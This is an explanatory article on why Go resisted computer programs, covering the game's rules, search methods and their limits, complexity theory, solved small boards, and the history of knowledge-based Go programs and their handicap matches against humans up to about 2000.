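# Why Go Was Hard for Computers, and Which Methods Carried Over to Other Problems

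## The game, the programs and the words needed to follow them

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 3,000 years ago and has only a handful of rules. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey by Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, estimates that about 27 million people play it. The first Go program dates from 1968. For almost fifty years after that, no program could match the best human players on the full-size board, although computers had overtaken the world champions at draughts and chess in the 1990s. Between 2015 and 2017, AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat the strongest professionals by combining look-ahead with judgement learned from games.

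This history raises the questions of why a game with such short rules was hard for computers for so long, and which of the methods that finally worked are useful for other problems. Answering them requires some knowledge of the game and of how a program looks for a move.

### Stones, liberties and capture

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, which gives 361 points. The board starts empty, and Black plays first. Stones never move once placed, but they can be removed. The British Go Association's *How to Play* advises beginners to start on a 9 by 9 board, where the rules are the same and a game is much shorter. Programmers have also long used the small board for testing.

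A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of the same colour on neighbouring points form a string and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a string's last liberty, all its stones come off the board as prisoners.

A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. Matthews, in *Sufficient but not necessary*, sets out the check in steps that a programmer could copy: put the stone down, remove any enemy strings that now have no liberties, and only then check that the new stone's own string has at least one. A capturing move passes this check because removing the enemy stones gives the new stone a liberty.

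Another rule, called ko (Japanese for "eternity"), prevents endless repetition. In some shapes, White can capture a single stone and Black could retake at once, returning the board to its earlier position. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so Black must first play somewhere else. Black will look for a threat, a move that White has to answer, and may retake after the answer. A fight over one stone in one corner can therefore depend on how many threats each player has on the rest of the board. Because of ko, the stones on the board do not fully determine which moves are legal, so a program must also store the last capture.

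### Two eyes, and a position that turns on one stone

Suppose White has completely surrounded a black string that has two separate empty points inside it. To capture the string, White would have to fill both points. But a white stone on either point would have no liberties and, with the other point still open, would capture nothing, so the move is illegal. Players call such inner points eyes. A group (one string, or several close together) with two eyes is alive, which means the opponent cannot capture it. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead. Nobody needs to capture a dead group, because the players remove its stones at the end of the game.

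Here is a small position on the bottom edge of the board. X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and dots and the letters a, b and c are empty points.

```
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  .
.  O  X  X  X  X  X  O  .
.  O  X  a  b  c  X  O  .
```

White has cut off seven black stones, which have three empty points inside, a, b and c. The group lives if Black plays at b, because a and c then become two eyes, but it dies if White plays there first. The beginners' lessons on Pandanet, a Go server, include the same three-point shape.

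White needs several moves to capture the black group. Suppose White has played b and Black plays elsewhere. White adds a stone at a, which leaves Black a single liberty at c. Black plays c and captures both white stones. White plays b again, in a space that is now two points wide, and Black captures that stone by playing a. White then plays b a third time and captures nine black stones. Until that move, Black was ahead on captures, three to nil.

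The group can be any size. If it had a tail of thirty more black stones running towards the centre, with white stones on both sides and no room for another eye, the stone at b would decide their fate too. Small changes in the shape of the enclosed space matter just as much. A black group around four empty points in a row lives even if White moves first, but one around four points in a square dies even if Black moves first.

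A group is alive if every attack on it has an adequate reply, and Matthews compares this to a certain kind of definition in mathematics. In Othello, where players also compete for safe ground, the capture rule makes it obvious that a piece in the corner is permanently safe. In Go, someone usually has to work through the attacks to tell whether a group is safe. Even "two eyes" is only a very good rule of thumb, because groups can survive without them in a local stalemate called seki. In a seki, two opposing groups press against each other, and whoever tries to finish the capture loses their own stones.

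### Counting, ranks and handicaps

The game ends when both players pass. Each player scores one point for every empty point of territory, the area their stones surround, and one for every prisoner, including the dead stones removed at the end. In the position above, White's stone at b leaves White with seven prisoners and nine empty points, for a total of 16. If the black group had lived, Black would have scored 2 points there. The thirty-stone tail would add another 60 to White's score, since each dead stone counts once as a prisoner and once for the point it vacates.

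If the players disagree about whether a group is dead, they keep playing until the answer is clear on the board. Scoring systems vary, but the 2012 survey notes that the major ones almost always produce the same winner. Once the players have played everything out, a few lines of code can compute the score. Unlike many other problems, Go therefore has a verifier, a procedure that reliably determines whether a result is correct or how good it is.

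Moving first is worth about 7 points, so in an even game White receives compensation, called komi. It is usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places up to nine handicap stones before White's first move. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades, from around 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, and then up through the dan grades. A difference of one rank corresponds to one handicap stone. Professionals have their own dan scale, with 9 dan at the top. For programs, which can play each other thousands of times, researchers tend to prefer Elo, a rating scale from chess. A player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four.

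### How a program looks for a move

Go has no dice and no hidden cards, so a program that knows the rules could in principle find the best move by trying every legal move from the current position, every reply to each of those, and so on to the end of every possible game. These sequences of moves form the branches of the game tree. In tic-tac-toe the tree is small. Nine squares allow at most 362,880 orders of play, so a computer can quickly play out every game, mark each one as a win, a loss or a draw, and work backwards to find the best first move.

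This method of working backwards is called minimax. On the program's turn, a position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it, and on the opponent's turn it takes the lowest. In this example, the program has three possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The numbers are the program's lead in points after each reply.

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Worth |
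|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The program should play C. Move B holds out the prospect of a 12-point lead, but only against an opponent who blunders.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. After finding that A is worth 3, the program evaluates the first reply to B and gets a 2. B cannot be worth more than 2, whatever the second reply leads to, so the program skips that reply. This avoids examining one of the six positions in this tree, and the saving is much greater in larger trees. With 35 legal moves in each position, about the average in chess, looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million final positions. If the program happens to try the best moves first, alpha-beta search has to examine only about 2,450 of them. The average number of legal moves in a position is called the branching factor, and in Go it is about 250.

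Even with such savings, no program can search chess or Go from the opening to the end of the game. The survey by Gelly and colleagues describes full minimax as "utterly intractable for most interesting games". In practice, programs stop after some number of moves and score the positions reached with an evaluation function, a rule that assigns a number to a position without playing the game out. Minimax then treats those numbers as if they were final results. In chess, a crude rule works fairly well: add up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The obvious equivalent in Go would be to count captured stones. In the position with the points a, b and c, that count does not change when White kills the group, and for several moves afterwards it changes in the wrong direction. A useful score would have to reflect that the group is dead, which depends on future moves.

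### Programs that learn

A programmer can write an evaluation function by hand or have the computer learn one, and the learning methods that worked for Go used neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. The formula is arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. In training, a computer runs examples through the formula and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to bring the output closer to the right answer.

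AlphaGo had two main kinds of network. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that both took in the board much like a small image. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, which makes it an evaluation function that nobody wrote by hand.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, from a reward instead of from correct answers. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, explained it to Hurley in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* roughly like this: after a win, training makes the program more likely to play the kinds of moves it played in that game, and after a loss, less likely. The method needs a great many games because each game gives only one result as feedback on a hundred or more moves, both good and bad.

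In self-play, a program trains on games against itself or its earlier versions, so its opponent improves as it does. It can play as many games as the hardware allows and needs no human game records.

### A short timeline

- 1968: Albert Zobrist writes the first Go program as part of his doctoral work on pattern recognition at the University of Wisconsin.
- 1970s to early 2000s: Programmers encode human Go knowledge by hand, as stored patterns, rules of thumb and small local searches.
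- 2006: Rémi Coulom introduces Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which judges moves by playing fast, partly random games to the end and spends most effort on the moves that do well or remain uncertain.
- 2015 to 2016: AlphaGo, which adds neural networks to MCTS, beats the European champion Fan Hui and then Lee Sedol, one of the world's top professionals.
- 2017 to 2018: AlphaGo Zero learns without human games. AlphaZero applies the same recipe to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.
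- 2019 to today: David Wu releases KataGo, a free open-source program that volunteers' computers now help to train. Its July 2026 version is the first official release to support transformers, the type of network behind language models.

### What could answer the two questions

Mathematics can answer part of the question of why Go was hard for computers. One can count the legal positions, or prove how the effort needed for perfect play grows with the size of the board. Such proofs are certain, but they concern perfect play, and beating a human champion takes less than that. The record of the hand-written programs is less conclusive but more relevant, because it documents where capable people got stuck and on what kinds of position. It is harder to know whether the difficulty lay in the game or simply in slow computers and very little money.

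Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a program and measure how much weaker it plays. But one component can compensate for the loss of another, so a part that seems unnecessary in one program may be essential in another. Matches measure the strength of the whole program. A handicap match measures the gap between program and human in stones, though a few games against one professional are a small sample. An opponent built to find weaknesses can expose failures that ordinary matches would not reveal.

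Most of the evidence on whether the methods carry over comes from case reports, in which a team applied some of the Go methods to another game, or to a problem in science or engineering, and published the result. Teams seldom publish failed attempts, and a report without a comparison can't show whether a simpler method would have worked as well. Go is also an unusually convenient problem. Dean points out that its rules are known exactly, so a program can use them to plan, and that a single reward comes at the end. Success in a field without those conveniences is stronger evidence that the methods carry over than success in another board game.

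Before 2016, a number of people wrote down when they expected computers to beat the best human Go players and what they thought it would take. These forecasts bear on both questions, and they record what people understood about Go's difficulty without the benefit of hindsight.

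## What the mathematics says about Go's difficulty

### How large the game is

Explanations of why Go was hard for computers usually begin with its size. Go has a branching factor (the number of moves available each turn) of about 250, and a game lasts about 150 turns, counting each player's move as one turn. The figures for chess are about 35 and 80. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives the number of possible move sequences as bᵈ, where b is the branching factor and d is the number of turns. That is about 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10¹²³ for chess. Both numbers far exceed the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no program will ever search every sequence in either game.

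The figure of 10³⁶⁰ covers only games of typical length. Captures keep reopening points, so a game can last a very long time before it has to repeat a position. According to the American Go E-Journal (2016), the number of possible games is "more than a googolplex", which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Even a 2 by 2 board, which has only 57 legal positions, allows 386,356,909,593 games.

Both of those small-board numbers come from *Combinatorics of Go* by Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), who also counted the legal positions on the full board. A position is legal if every string has at least one liberty. On the 2 by 2 board, each of the four points can be empty, black or white, giving 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. Sixteen are illegal because they have no empty point, and eight more because a single stone between two enemy stones has no liberty, which leaves 57 legal positions. The 19 by 19 board has 3³⁶¹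 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². About 1.2% of these are legal, and the exact count, which Tromp announced in January 2016, is a 171-digit number close to 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰.

There are too many positions to list one by one, so Tromp's program filled the board point by point and stored only the state of the frontier between the filled and unfilled parts: the colours along it, which strings there still lacked a liberty, and which of those were connected. Two partly filled boards with the same frontier can be completed in the same ways, so the program handled them together. For chess, Tromp told Motherboard, "we'll never know the exact number". The current estimate is about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴.

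| | Chess | Go, 19 by 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves per turn | about 35 | about 250 |
| Turns per game | about 80 | about 150 |
| Sequences of moves | about 10¹²³ | about 10³⁶⁰ |
| Legal positions | about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ (estimate) | about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ (exact count known) |

Large numbers like these rule out brute force, but a game can have them without being hard. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. Adding heaps can make the game tree arbitrarily large, yet a short calculation always finds a perfect move. Similarly, a computer could complete Tromp's count of 10¹⁷⁰ cases because the cases had a structure it could use.

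### How far ahead a program can look

The branching factor has a more direct effect on a program that looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position. At its best, alpha-beta search examines only about the square root of the bᵈ final positions, so a program that can examine a billion (10⁹) of them can search a tree with 10¹⁸. A tree of that size is nearly 12 moves deep in chess, where 35 to the power 11.7 is about 10¹⁸, but only 7 or 8 moves deep in Go, where 250 to the power 7.5 is about 10¹⁸. To search 12 moves ahead in Go, the program would have to examine about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ final positions. That is 240,000 times as many, which would take about eighteen doublings of computer speed.

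Seven or eight moves is a very short sequence in Go, where beginners soon learn to follow much longer ones. The standard example is the ladder, a forced chase. In this diagram, White makes the odd-numbered moves and Black the even-numbered ones.

```
.  .  O  .  .  .  .
.  O  X  1  .  .  .
.  O  2  4  5  .  .
.  .  3  6  8  9  .
.  .  .  7  .  .  .
```

White's move at 1 leaves the black stone with a single liberty. Black extends to 2 and has two liberties, White takes one of them at 3, and the chase zigzags down and to the right. It moves one point further along the diagonal every four moves, so eight points of open board are enough for a ladder of more than 30 moves. If the path is clear, Black runs into the edge and loses the whole string. If a black stone stands in the way, the string can connect to it and escape, leaving White with a row of weak stones that Black can attack. Whether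 the first move is good therefore depends on a stone on the far side of the board, and a search that tries every legal move to a depth of eight can't determine the outcome.

A search restricted to the chase avoids this problem because Black has one move each time and White has two worth trying. A 32-move ladder therefore contains at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lines, and most of those stop early because White's wrong choice lets Black escape. Deep search takes little computation when it can be limited to the moves that matter. It is also unnecessary when the program can evaluate a position well without looking further. Silver and colleagues note that cutting the search short and estimating the result had produced superhuman programs in chess, draughts and Othello, but that people believed this approach to be intractable in Go.

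The 9 by 9 board helps separate these explanations. It has at most 81 moves per turn, so a search of the same billion final positions reaches more than nine moves ahead. It also has fewer than 3⁸¹ legal positions (about 4 × 10³⁸), roughly a millionth of the estimate for chess. Programs were still weak at 9 by 9 Go for decades, although they should have played it about as well as chess if size were the only difficulty.

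### Complexity classes

Computer scientists have also studied how fast the work of solving a Go position grows with the size of the board. They generalize the game to an n by n board and ask whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. They then assign this yes-or-no question to a complexity class.

- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially (like n² or n³) with the size of the input, however long it takes.
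- EXPTIME contains the problems it can solve in a time that grows at most exponentially.
- EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for the hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it.

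Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in *Go Is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980) that Go is PSPACE-hard. They started from a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. One player wants the formula to come out true and the other wants it false, and deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete. They turned the formula into a map of places joined by arrows, where players take turns moving along an arrow to an unvisited place and whoever gets stuck loses. Because a Go board is flat, they redrew the map so that no arrows cross, then translated it into a Go position. A fast way to decide who wins from any Go position would therefore also decide who wins the game on any such formula.

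If games always ended after a polynomial number of moves, Go would also belong to PSPACE, since a program could work through the tree one line at a time and keep only the current line in memory. But with several kos on the board, the basic ko rule still lets a game last for exponentially many moves. J. M. Robson used this in 1983 to prove that Go under the basic ko rule is EXPTIME-complete. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* notes that the 1980 proof involves no kos, while Robson's depends on them. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for an EXPTIME-complete problem, so none exists for Go under the basic ko rule.

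The Chinese rules as written include a stricter rule, superko, which forbids recreating any earlier position on the whole board. This makes every game finite, but it can make the question harder, because a move's legality now depends on the entire history of the game. In 1984 Robson showed that chess and draughts become EXPSPACE-complete when a rule of this kind is added. His method did not work for Go, which he left as an open question. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) made the first progress on it by proving that superko Go is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes both the position and a compact logical circuit that computes whether any given position has already occurred. The question is still open if the input is only a position, or a position with an ordinary list of past moves.

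Individual parts of the game are hard in this sense too. Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp proved in 2000 that deciding whether a string can escape a ladder is PSPACE-complete. In the diagram above, each player has one good move at a time, but ladders can also leave the players with meaningful strategic choices, as Saffidine remarked in a mailing-list exchange (Tromp and Saffidine, 2018, *Paper "Complexity of Go" by Robson*). Wolfe proved a similar result for the last stage of a game in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*. His result holds even when every region still in dispute is small and living stones seal it off from the others.

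These theorems don't explain why Go was so hard for computers, though they are sometimes quoted as the reason. Generalised chess and draughts are also EXPTIME-complete, yet computers overtook the champions of both games twenty years earlier than in Go. The classification also depends on details that hardly matter to a player. Both generalised games become PSPACE-complete under a rule that declares a draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress, but nobody would expect that rule to make a grandmaster easier to beat.

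Another problem is that the theorems describe how difficulty grows with board size, while people play on a board of fixed size. A finite table could in principle list the right answer for every 19 by 19 position, so the standard game is trivial by the definitions of complexity theory. The proofs also rely on the hardest positions a mathematician can construct. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved the result for chess, wrote that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions", so a program can get such positions wrong and still win real games.

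### Adding up an endgame

Mathematics has helped more in practice with the last few points of a game. By then, walls of living stones have often divided the board into separate regions, so a move in one does not affect the others. Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe applied combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that are sums of smaller games, to such positions. According to Routledge's page for their 1994 book, *Mathematical Go: Chilling Gets the Last Point*, they solved real endgame problems that had "stumped professional Go players".

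The simplest region is a corridor of empty points with black walls and a white stone at its mouth. This one has three points.

```
X  X  X  X  O
X  .  .  a  O
X  X  X  X  O
```

If Black plays at a, the corridor is closed and holds 2 points of territory. If White plays there, a corridor of two points remains. Black can then close it and keep 1 point, or White can enter it and leave no territory.

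Suppose the only regions left are a corridor of three points and one of two, and it is White's turn. White does better to enter the longer corridor, although the two moves look equally good because each takes one point away from what Black could have secured. Entering the longer corridor leaves two corridors of two points. Black closes one, White enters the other, and Black gets 1 point. If White enters the shorter corridor instead, Black closes the longer one and gets 2 points.

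Berlekamp and Wolfe found a way to get this answer without searching. Since each of these moves gains about a point, they subtract a tax of one point per move, a method they call chilling. In the two-point corridor, Black's move secures 1 point and loses 1 to the tax, leaving 0. White's move leaves Black 0 points, but White's tax counts in Black's favour, which makes 1. The value of the region is halfway between these results, at ½. In the three-point corridor, Black's move is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and White's leaves a region worth ½ plus a tax of 1, which makes 1½, so the value is 1¼. The same steps give 2⅛ for a four-point corridor. *Like Cheating on an Exam*, a discussion on a Go forum, lists the same three values.

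The values can be added. The two corridors together are worth 1¾, and Black gets that total rounded down if White moves first (1 point) and rounded up if Black does (2 points). Players can also use the fractions to choose a move. Each move shifts the taxed total against the player who makes it, by ½ in the two-point corridor and by ¼ in the three-point corridor, so White should enter the longer one. With a four-point corridor added, the total is 3⅞ and Black gets 3 or 4 points. With a dozen corridors, a player would need only arithmetic, whereas a full search would have to try the moves in an enormous number of orders.

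Müller and Gasser built this theory into a Go program called Explorer, described in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (1996). Explorer finds the stones and territories that are certainly safe, splits the rest of the board into regions, and searches each region separately. These local searches must allow several moves in a row by the same player, since the opponent may play elsewhere. The program then adds up the results and picks a move. In their main example, which has seven regions, the sum takes several hundred characters to write out in full, and chilling makes it manageable. Explorer played a nontrivial class of endgames perfectly.

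The class is narrow, though. Ko creates loops, which the classical theory can't handle, and Müller and Gasser could often give only upper and lower limits for regions containing a ko. The walls must also be provably alive. When one stone is missing from their seven-region example, three of the regions are no longer strictly independent, because some white stones between them would die if Black got every move in all three. Many regions also have values that, unlike those of the corridors, are not simple numbers, which is why Wolfe's hardness result does not contradict the easy addition above. Most games are decided long before the board breaks up into sealed regions. In *Mathematical Go* (2002), a thread on the mailing list of the free program GNU Go, one of the program's developers was unsure whether the theory would have any application in GNU Go.

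### Boards that computers have solved

Another approach is to shrink the board until a program can prove the result of perfect play. A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that guarantees the best possible result from the starting position, and strongly solved when someone has found one for every legal position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved draughts in 2007.

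In 2003, van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk, in *Solving Go on small boards*, solved the 5 by 5 board with a program called MIGOS, which combined alpha-beta search with a method for recognising territory that the opponent can never invade. They found that Black wins all 25 points by starting in the centre. Six years later van der Werf and Winands, in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, extended the results to most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, a twelfth of the normal size. They also found several errors in solutions that human experts had published for these boards.

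MIGOS used a simplified ko rule. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solved the same boards, and some new ones, under the superko rule. The table gives Black's winning margin with perfect play on some of the larger boards, and the number of search steps each proof took.

| Board | Points on the board | Black wins by | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 25 | 2 billion |
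| 4 by 7 | 28 | 12 | 82 billion |
| 3 by 10 | 30 | 8 | 340 billion |
| 5 by 6 | 30 | 4 | 1.6 trillion |

The winning margins follow no obvious pattern. Adding one row to the 5 by 5 board reduces a total victory to a win by 4 points, so the solutions for small boards are little guide to larger ones. The margin can also depend heavily on the ko rule. On the 4 by 7 board, Black wins by all 28 points under the simplified rule but by only 12 under superko, because White has a defence in which superko forbids Black's necessary recapture for recreating an earlier position.

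On boards with at least two rows, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added. Kharma and Schintke estimate that the 6 by 6 board would take 10¹⁴ steps or more, about 50 days on one of their 192-thread machines. If this rate held up to 361 points, the full board would need at least 10¹¹⁰ times as much work as the 5 by 6 board. On 7 by 7, researchers have instead tried to solve an easier variant called Killall-Go, in which Black places two stones on the first turn and must then capture everything. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes Killall-Go solvers that use a neural network, trained in the style of AlphaZero, to predict how large a proof will be.

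### Solving a game and playing it well

No one has proved the result of ordinary 7 by 7 Go under perfect play, but Black probably wins by 9 points. The Chinese professional Li Zhe reached that conclusion through his own analysis in 2015, and *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015) reported it to other programmers. KataGo's opening books, large trees of analysed openings for small boards, agree. KataGo's developers expanded the 7 by 7 book to fifty times its early size, and the program hardly ever changed its evaluation of an important line. They suspect that most of its preferred lines are optimal, but say this is not a proof. On 8 by 8, the program changed its evaluations several times, and the February 2026 update of the 9 by 9 books was still changing supposed draws to wins or losses.

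A strong program can also make mistakes on a board that others have solved. The blog post *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo* reports that on the 5 by 5 board, KataGo at first ranks an inferior sixth move highest and corrects itself only after more search. The post attributes this to a lack of training on boards that small.

A proof takes a lot of computation because it needs an answer to every legal reply, including bad ones. On the full board, even alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would have to examine about 10¹⁸⁰ final positions. To beat a champion, a program only has to choose better moves than the human does in the positions that arise. Although a comparable proof for chess would have meant examining about 10⁶² final positions, chess programs beat champions in the 1990s with a deep search and a simple piece count. Go programmers had neither, and until 2006 most of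 them tried to compensate by writing down what human players know.

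## What hand-written Go programs achieved and where they stuck, 1968 to 2005

Albert Zobrist's program of 1968 could just about beat a beginner, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Ten years later, Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox reported that their program, Interim.2, had beaten a 22-kyu player, which is still close to beginner level. Programs improved a good deal after that, and by the 1990s the leading ones had similar parts. The best account of how these parts fitted together is *Computer Go* (2001), a survey by Bouzy and Cazenave, who both wrote such programs.

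### How a knowledge-based program chose a move

The program first listed the strings on the board and worked out which ones belonged together. To test a pair of black strings, it ran a small search near the gap between them, in which White moved first and tried to cut. If Black could still connect, the program put both strings in the same group, since strings that White can't separate are effectively one string. Two strings that share two liberties need no search, because Black can answer a white move at one liberty by playing at the other.

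Next came the empty space around the stones. Zobrist's method for this outlived the rest of his program. Black stones get a positive number and white stones a negative one, and the numbers spread to neighbouring points over several rounds. Bruno Bouzy later added a phase in which they shrink back. For Black, his rules are roughly as follows (White's are the same with the signs reversed):

- Spreading: a point that is positive or zero, and has no negative neighbour, gains 1 for every positive neighbour.
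- Shrinking: a positive point loses 1 for every neighbour that is zero or negative, but stops at zero.

The first grid shows three black stones in the top left corner of a large board, each with a starting value of 64. The second shows the values after two rounds of spreading, and the third shows them after three more rounds of shrinking.

```
 stones             spread twice           then shrunk 3 times
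 .  .  X  .  .       2   2  67   2   1       2   2  67   0   0
 .  .  .  .  .       2   4   4   3   0       2   4   4   0   0
 X  .  X  .  .      67   4  68   2   1      67   4  66   0   0
 .  .  .  .  .       2   3   2   2   0       0   0   0   0   0
 .  .  .  .  .       1   0   1   0   0       0   0   0   0   0
```

Six empty points are still positive at the end, and these are the points a player would call Black's territory, even though the wall around them has two holes. Bouzy chose the number of shrinking rounds so that a lone stone in the open ends up with no territory. This requires d(d − 1) + 1 rounds of shrinking after d rounds of spreading, or 21 after five. The free program GNU Go used the 5/21 version for territory, and 5/10 and 4/0 for looser spheres of influence.

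The method fails if White puts a stone inside the corner, one step diagonally from the corner point. The other five points of the territory then stay at zero. Black can normally capture that stone with good replies and keep the corner, but the arithmetic treats a dead stone the same as a living one.

The program therefore had to judge life and death. Bouzy's program, Indigo, declared a group dead only if it had too few eyes, too little open space around it, no friendly group to join, and no enemy group nearby that it might capture first. Indigo then switched the dead stones to the other colour, merged them with the stones around them and examined the board again, because one group's death can save its neighbours. When it found no more dead groups, it added up the points for each side.

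Other programs relied more on local searches. Many Faces of Go, by the American programmer David Fotland, ran separate searches for capturing a string, connecting two strings, making an eye and killing a group. The order of the steps varied too. According to its manual, GNU Go checks which strings the opponent can capture before it computes influence.

The program proposed moves by comparing the board with a library of patterns. A pattern is a small diagram with a suggested move and often a condition, such as that a string must have at least two more liberties outside the diagram. Bouzy and Cazenave put the typical library at about 3,000 patterns. Goemate, one of the strongest programs, had only 40, while Cazenave's Golois had millions, which another program had generated.

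Finally, the program chose among the proposed moves. Go Intellect had about twenty move generators, most of them tied to a goal such as attacking a weak group or enlarging a territory, and it combined their scores. If one move scored far above the rest and passed a check for obvious blunders, Go Intellect played it without further search. If several moves had similar scores, it searched a few moves ahead on the whole board. Go4++ tried about 40 moves, scored the position after each, and played the one with the highest score. Handtalk, Goemate's predecessor, considered only about four moves at this stage and did very little search. Chen Zhixing, who wrote Handtalk, thought many other things mattered more.

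### Why the programs could not score a position

In chess, counting pieces is a fairly reliable way for a program to judge a position once no captures are pending, and a short search through the captures usually reaches such a position. The nearest equivalent in Go is to count each side's stones and the empty points that only its stones touch. This count is correct when the players have filled in everything that can be filled in. Bouzy and Cazenave estimated from programs playing against themselves that this takes about 720 moves on a full-size board. People stop after about 250 because they can already see which stones are dead.

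A program that stops earlier must also determine this, and it often can't do so by examining one group at a time. In this position on the bottom edge, all the outside stones belong to living groups.

```
O  O  O  O  X  X  X  X
O  X  X  X  O  O  O  X
O  a  b  X  O  c  d  X
```

Four black stones and four white stones are cut off next to each other. Each group has two empty points inside, which is room for one eye, so a program that examined the groups separately would classify both as dead. But the group that captures the other survives. If Black moves first, Black plays d, White plays a, and Black captures four stones by playing c. If White moves first, White plays a and wins the race in the same way. The player who moves first gains 8 points, four for the prisoners and four for the points they vacate.

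Without the second X in the top row, White's group has a third liberty, and White wins the race even if Black moves first. Removing that one stone, which is outside the fight, changes the score by 16 points.

Bouzy and Cazenave concluded from such cases that a Go evaluation function, unlike one in chess, has to run searches of its own to settle connections, eyes and captures before it can return a number. This makes each evaluation slow, so the program can run only a few, and an error in any local search can make the total wrong. They considered a good evaluation function "undoubtedly the biggest obstacle" in computer Go.

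Thomas Wolf's GoTools used search to solve life-and-death problems at the level of a 5-dan amateur, and it found a mistake in a published collection. But the group had to be completely enclosed, with at most thirteen empty points. The groups that matter in a real game are usually still open on one side, and their neighbours may also be at risk of capture.

Most of the top programs had full-time programmers by the last Ing Cup, the main world championship for programs. Yet computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* reports that groups coming back to life decided three crucial games. In one of them, the Korean program Fungo was 15 points ahead with nothing left to contest. The rules did not penalise stones played inside the opponent's territory, so Go4++ kept playing there for another 90 moves. Fungo passed about ten times, Go4++ got a group to live through a ko, and Fungo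 lost. In another game, Many Faces of Go showed a lead of about 5 points near the end and turned out to have lost by 9.

Writing better rules became harder as the programs grew. Bouzy and Cazenave describe adding knowledge to fix one kind of position and finding that it interfered with other rules and made the program play worse. Strong players had this problem as much as weak ones, because they too forgot the exceptions to their own rules. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) still considered knowledge-based programs "very difficult to improve".

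### The record against people

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan, which sponsored the championship, also offered prizes to programs that could beat human players. Each year's winning program could play three local youngsters, often no more than 12 years old and about as strong as a 6-dan amateur. The program started with a large handicap, and the prizes rose as the handicap fell, up to more than a million US dollars for winning without one. The results below come from Fotland's website, Smart Games, the British Go Association, and computer-go.info, an archive of tournament results.

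| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Result of the three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | won the match |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | lost all three |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 | won two |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 | won two |
| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | won two |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | lost all three |

From 1991 to 1997 the winning handicap fell by about one stone a year. Then it stopped falling, and nobody won a prize at fewer than 11 stones.

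computer-go.info rates Handtalk in 1997 at about 6 kyu, the level of a respectable club player, because it held its own against a 6-dan with an 11-stone handicap and each stone counts as one rank. But in 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave Handtalk 20 stones and won, which by the same arithmetic would make it about 25 kyu. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but according to computer-go.info it mattered more that he had studied the program's mistakes over many games, while the youngsters had only a few minutes' practice.

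The most famous of these games took place in August 1998, at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe. Martin Müller, a 6-dan amateur and the author of the program Explorer, gave Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and beat it by six points. Many Faces was among the best programs in the world, and it won that year's Ing Cup a few months later.

The program played Black and started with 29 stones on the board. Müller (2001), who played White, acknowledges in *Two Representative Computer Go Games* that most of its moves were reasonable. He began by scattering stones around to look for weaknesses. In the bottom left corner, a confused ko fight left a black group with one eye, and the program wasted many moves trying to save it. Late in the game he cut off a second group, in the bottom right. It appeared to have two safe places for eyes, but they depended on each other, and he found a combination that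 exploited this and killed the group. One would expect a program that adds up local results to miss such a dependence.

Martin Müller knew better than almost anyone how Go programs worked, but he later wrote on a mailing list that, unlike Gailly, he had not practised for such games. He also thought Many Faces had chosen the wrong strategy, fighting a stronger player on even terms when it could have played slow, safe moves and kept much of its lead. But playing style can't be the whole explanation, because a few weeks earlier the professional Janice Kim had beaten Handtalk after giving it more than twenty stones.

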